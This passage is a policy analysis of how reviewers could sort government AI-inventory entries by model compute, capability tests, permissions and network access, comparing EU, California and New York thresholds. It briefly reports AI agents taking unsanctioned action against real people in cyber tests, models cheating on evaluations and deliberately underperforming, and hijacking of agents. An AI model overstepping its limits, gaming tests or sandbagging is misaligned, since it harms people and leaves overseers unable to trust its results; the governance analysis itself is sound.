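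Even an agency that uses AI only to write code has some reason to worry, because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) sometimes exceed their instructions. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An intruder might also take control of an agent that already has access to an agency's files. How often either would happen in ordinary office work is unknown. A register of government systems also would not cover criminals who rent the same model.

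### Seven signals

| Signal | What it predicts | How it fails | Who must disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which test results apply | Vendors can change the model without renaming the product | EU model providers, to companies that build on their models |
| Training compute | Roughly how capable the model is | Misses small models that perform well | EU providers above the legal threshold, to the European Commission |
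| Developer size | Whether the firm can afford to train leading models | Misses well-funded firms with few sales | Large developers, to New York from 2027 |
| Capability test results | What the model can do at its best | Tests can be too short, flawed or out of date | Large developers publish summaries in California, and in New York from 2027 |
| Permission to act | How much the system could do before a person notices | Permissions change after launch | Nobody; OMB dropped its question in 2025 |
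| Network access | Which other systems it could reach | Another tool may provide an indirect route | Nobody |
| Scale of use | How many people one fault could affect | One agent with wide access may be riskier than 10,000 chatbots | US agencies, for grouped uses only |

Reviewers need information from both developers and agencies. Developers know a model's version, training compute and test results, while agencies know its permissions, network access and number of users. A very capable model is less dangerous to an agency if it has no access to anything than if it has an administrator's password.

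Developer size is a weak signal because smaller firms catch up quickly. In 2026 AISI compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will also match the most recent jumps in performance.

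### The thresholds now in law

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Developer's yearly revenue | No test | More than $500 million for the full duties | More than $500 million for the full duties |
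| Can officials add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has "high impact capabilities", so the developer has extra duties to test it and reduce its risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model isn't dangerous, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Keeping a model in-house may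 not exempt it, according to Andrš in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026).

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside testers were involved. They must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer doesn't have to assess what a federal agency does with its model. But a federal reviewer can read the published summaries at no cost.

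New York will have the closest thing to a register of developers. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts, and to renew it every two years. The statement doesn't have to list the company's models, although the office in charge can require more information. Unlike federal agencies' AI reviewers, the office charges developers proportionate shares of its costs, which could let its staff grow with its workload.

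California and New York both narrowed their laws through amendments. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The first version of New York's act, summarised by JD Supra, also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output, but the amended definition omits that clause.

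Federal testing before release is harder to describe. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026).

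Some joint work by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, is public, including a 2026 finding that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models at cyber tasks. But agency reviewers can't link the government's other results to inventory entries unless the government shares those results with their agencies.

### For and against compute thresholds

Compute has practical advantages as a first filter. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that officials can count and detect it, and that only a few firms make the chips. Capability also tends to rise with compute. Developers usually know roughly how much a training run will need before they start, so regulators can be warned before there is a finished model to test. Sorting models by one number also takes almost no staff time.

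However, a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to raising it. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, although it requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary.

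This could spread scrutiny too thinly across models instead of office tools. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If, hypothetically, 40 models passed the threshold, the unit would have less than one person for each. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold, though mainly to spare their own companies work.

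The threshold also misses capable models below it, and developers can aim for that. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to do so:

- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists
- reuse parts of existing models
- expand an existing model
- let the model do much more computing each time it answers

To illustrate the last method, the paper suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below all three legal thresholds. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the Act's threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach or the tools built around them.

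Developers also report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check the figures. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year, considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them. The EU's design comes closest to using it this way, since the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold and exempt models above it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* sets out the criteria for designating smaller models, which still begin with the number of parameters, the training data and compute.

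### How far to trust a test result

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but a low score can be misleading. AISI has shown that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a model may look safe because the test ended early. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make scores hard to interpret. A model may also deliberately underperform, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this.

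Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold between annual inventories. Newer models then exceeded the trend.

A developer's rating is more useful when someone else has checked it. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for instance, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI's results support it. For a less prominent model, a reviewer may have only the developer's rating. Each entry in a register of test results should therefore give the date, the computing budget, the tester's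 name and whether the safeguards were on.

### A procedure for sorting entries

Reviewers could use this information without examining every entry in depth. They would start by having each model tested once and linking every use of it to the result. Suppose a full test takes 200 hours, and the 102 inventory entries involving Microsoft's Copilot run on four versions of a model. Testing every entry would take 20,400 hours, but testing each version would take 800. Instead of running the tests themselves, agencies could rely on a national institute, much as a hospital relies on a drug regulator, and enter the model's identifier on the form. If a later test found more dangerous capabilities, reviewers could find every affected use at once.

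For each use, the agency would then ask what the system could do if it malfunctioned or an intruder took it over, and who would suffer if its output were wrong. The answers lead to different kinds of review.

| Use | High-impact label? | Dangerous capability? | Access | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing staff meetings | No | No | Audio only | List it and include it in random samples |
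| Drafting letters with a frontier model | No | Yes | No tools or network | Confirm the settings, then treat as above |
| Coding agent that runs on the same model | No | Yes | Runs code on the agency's network | Review security before launch |
| Formula that flags benefit claims as fraud | Yes | No | Claimants' records | Check error rates and appeals |

Under the current rules, an agency could report the coding agent as part of a group. OMB could prevent this by taking tools off the group list if they run on a model with a dangerous capability and can act on a network. It would not have to require individual entries for all office software.

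Agencies would also have to give written reasons for any change that reduces the checks. OMB already requires this when an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The same rule could cover moving a working system back to pilot status, or declaring that an agent no longer has network access. Someone outside the agency should be able to reverse these decisions, as White House reviewers of regulations can.

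Some changes should trigger a new review before the next annual inventory. A new model version should trigger one only if its test results are worse in some relevant way, since vendors update their models too often for a full review each time. New permissions, such as giving a model a password, should also trigger one. The EU's rule for modified models would miss most of these changes because it treats a company that alters someone else's model as a provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. Adding permissions uses no training compute.

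### What a random sample can show

Some high-risk systems will end up in the low tier even if the questions are good. In the 2025 inventory, that tier would hold the 3,166 entries that agencies did not mark high-impact. Reviewers could pick some of these entries at random and examine the systems they describe.

If reviewers examine 100 random entries from the tier and find no misses, they can say with the usual 95% confidence only that misses make up no more than about 3% of the tier, or some 95 systems. This is because, if a share p of the tier consists of misses, the chance that 100 random entries include none is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. If reviewers examine 300 entries and again find none, the limit falls to about 1%, or 32 systems. Dividing three by the number of entries examined gives a quick estimate of the limit.

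These limits assume that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only 80%, there could still be about 119 misses even when they find none in a sample of 100. Reviewers should therefore ask for documents and talk to the people who run the system, instead of rereading the agency's description. At two hours each (an invented figure), 300 entries would take 600 hours.

Sampling is much better for measuring how well agencies apply the label than for finding a few very dangerous systems. If the tier contained only five such systems, a sample of 300 would have a 39% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have to examine about 1,400 entries, nearly half the tier, to raise that chance to 95%. For very rare dangers, the link between uses and tested models works better because reviewers can search for every use of a dangerous model.

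Reviewers could still reasonably take more of the sample from Health and Human Services and NASA, which together left 869 entries unlabelled. About 82 of 300 randomly chosen entries would come from those two agencies. If reviewers take more than that, they would need to adjust for it when they estimate the government-wide rate. They would also need a separate sample of the group lists, which the 3,166 entries don't include.

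### Using AI to screen entries

An AI model could read all 3,611 entries and compare them with contracts and vendors' manuals, which no review office has time to do. It should be especially good at spotting inconsistencies, such as when two offices label the same tool differently. It could also work out which products probably run on a frontier model, which would partly make up for the missing field.

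A model that flags entries can't find what the agency left out unless another document mentions it. Officials could also learn which words trigger a flag, or run their drafts through a similar model until one passes. A single model is also likely to make the same mistake on every similar entry, whereas several human reviewers might not all make it.

Reviewers could measure this by examining the randomly sampled systems without seeing the AI's verdicts, then comparing the results. If they found ten high-risk systems and the AI had flagged nine, its estimated catch rate would be 90%. With only ten cases, though, the true rate could be as low as about 56%. Until reviewers have better figures, it would be safer to let the AI move entries up the queue but not clear them. It should also quote the wording behind each flag so that a person can check it quickly.

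### Harm from simple systems

Critics can fairly object that a focus on capability would draw attention away from crude software that already hurts people. In 2020, for example, California paused many valid unemployment claims using fraud scores that did not require a frontier model.

The frontier laws wouldn't cover a formula that wrongly stops benefits, however many families it affects. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control, none of which the formula does.

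This is a strong argument against replacing the high-impact label with a capability test, but a weaker one against using both, because the benefits formula in the table above would still get a full review. The two kinds of review could still compete for the same hours, though they need different specialists. Testing a model's hacking ability takes security specialists, while checking a benefits formula takes statisticians and people who know the programme. If a national institute tests the models, agencies mostly have to read its results. But a small agency with one AI specialist would still have to choose, and a dramatic test result could easily draw its attention away from a slow, familiar harm. Setting aside a fixed share of review time for each would reduce that risk.

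### Registers of models and agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that lists AI agents directly, with two levels of registration. Basic registration would give each agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would add its function, the person or company responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomously it works. The US inventory lacks several of these facts. The proposal would also give registered deployers legal protections, so they would have a reason to sign up. High-risk registers lack this incentive because listing a system brings only extra duties. However, overly generous protections could leave injured people without a remedy.

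*AgentHub* (2025) proposes a public directory in which people could find and verify agents. The planned evaluation would measure how much effort an entry takes, how accurate the entries are, and how often automatic checks block legitimate submissions compared with bad ones. It would also simulate floods of spam and emergency removals. Government registers have published almost no figures of this kind. Many publishers may be automated, according to the paper, in which case the list could grow without human effort while human reviewers would still have to keep up.

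Length would be a serious problem for any register of agents. One AISI study of what agents do covered 177,000 tools they can use, about 49 times the number of entries in the US inventory. An agency may also start and delete thousands of agents in a day. It would make more sense to register each set of permissions once, however many agents share it.

Registration doesn't guarantee control. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) finds that ways to register agents are becoming mainstream, but enforcement remains disjointed. The European Commission has described its thinking on agents as preliminary and has invited bids for help evaluating their safety.

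*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a model in which an agent must find out what the rules require and assemble the evidence before it does anything consequential, much as an official needs the right paperwork before making a large payment. A long list of registered agents would then matter less, because this check would apply whether or not a reviewer had read an agent's entry. Someone would still have to decide which actions count as consequential, and if the definition were too broad, the people approving requests could face a queue of routine ones.
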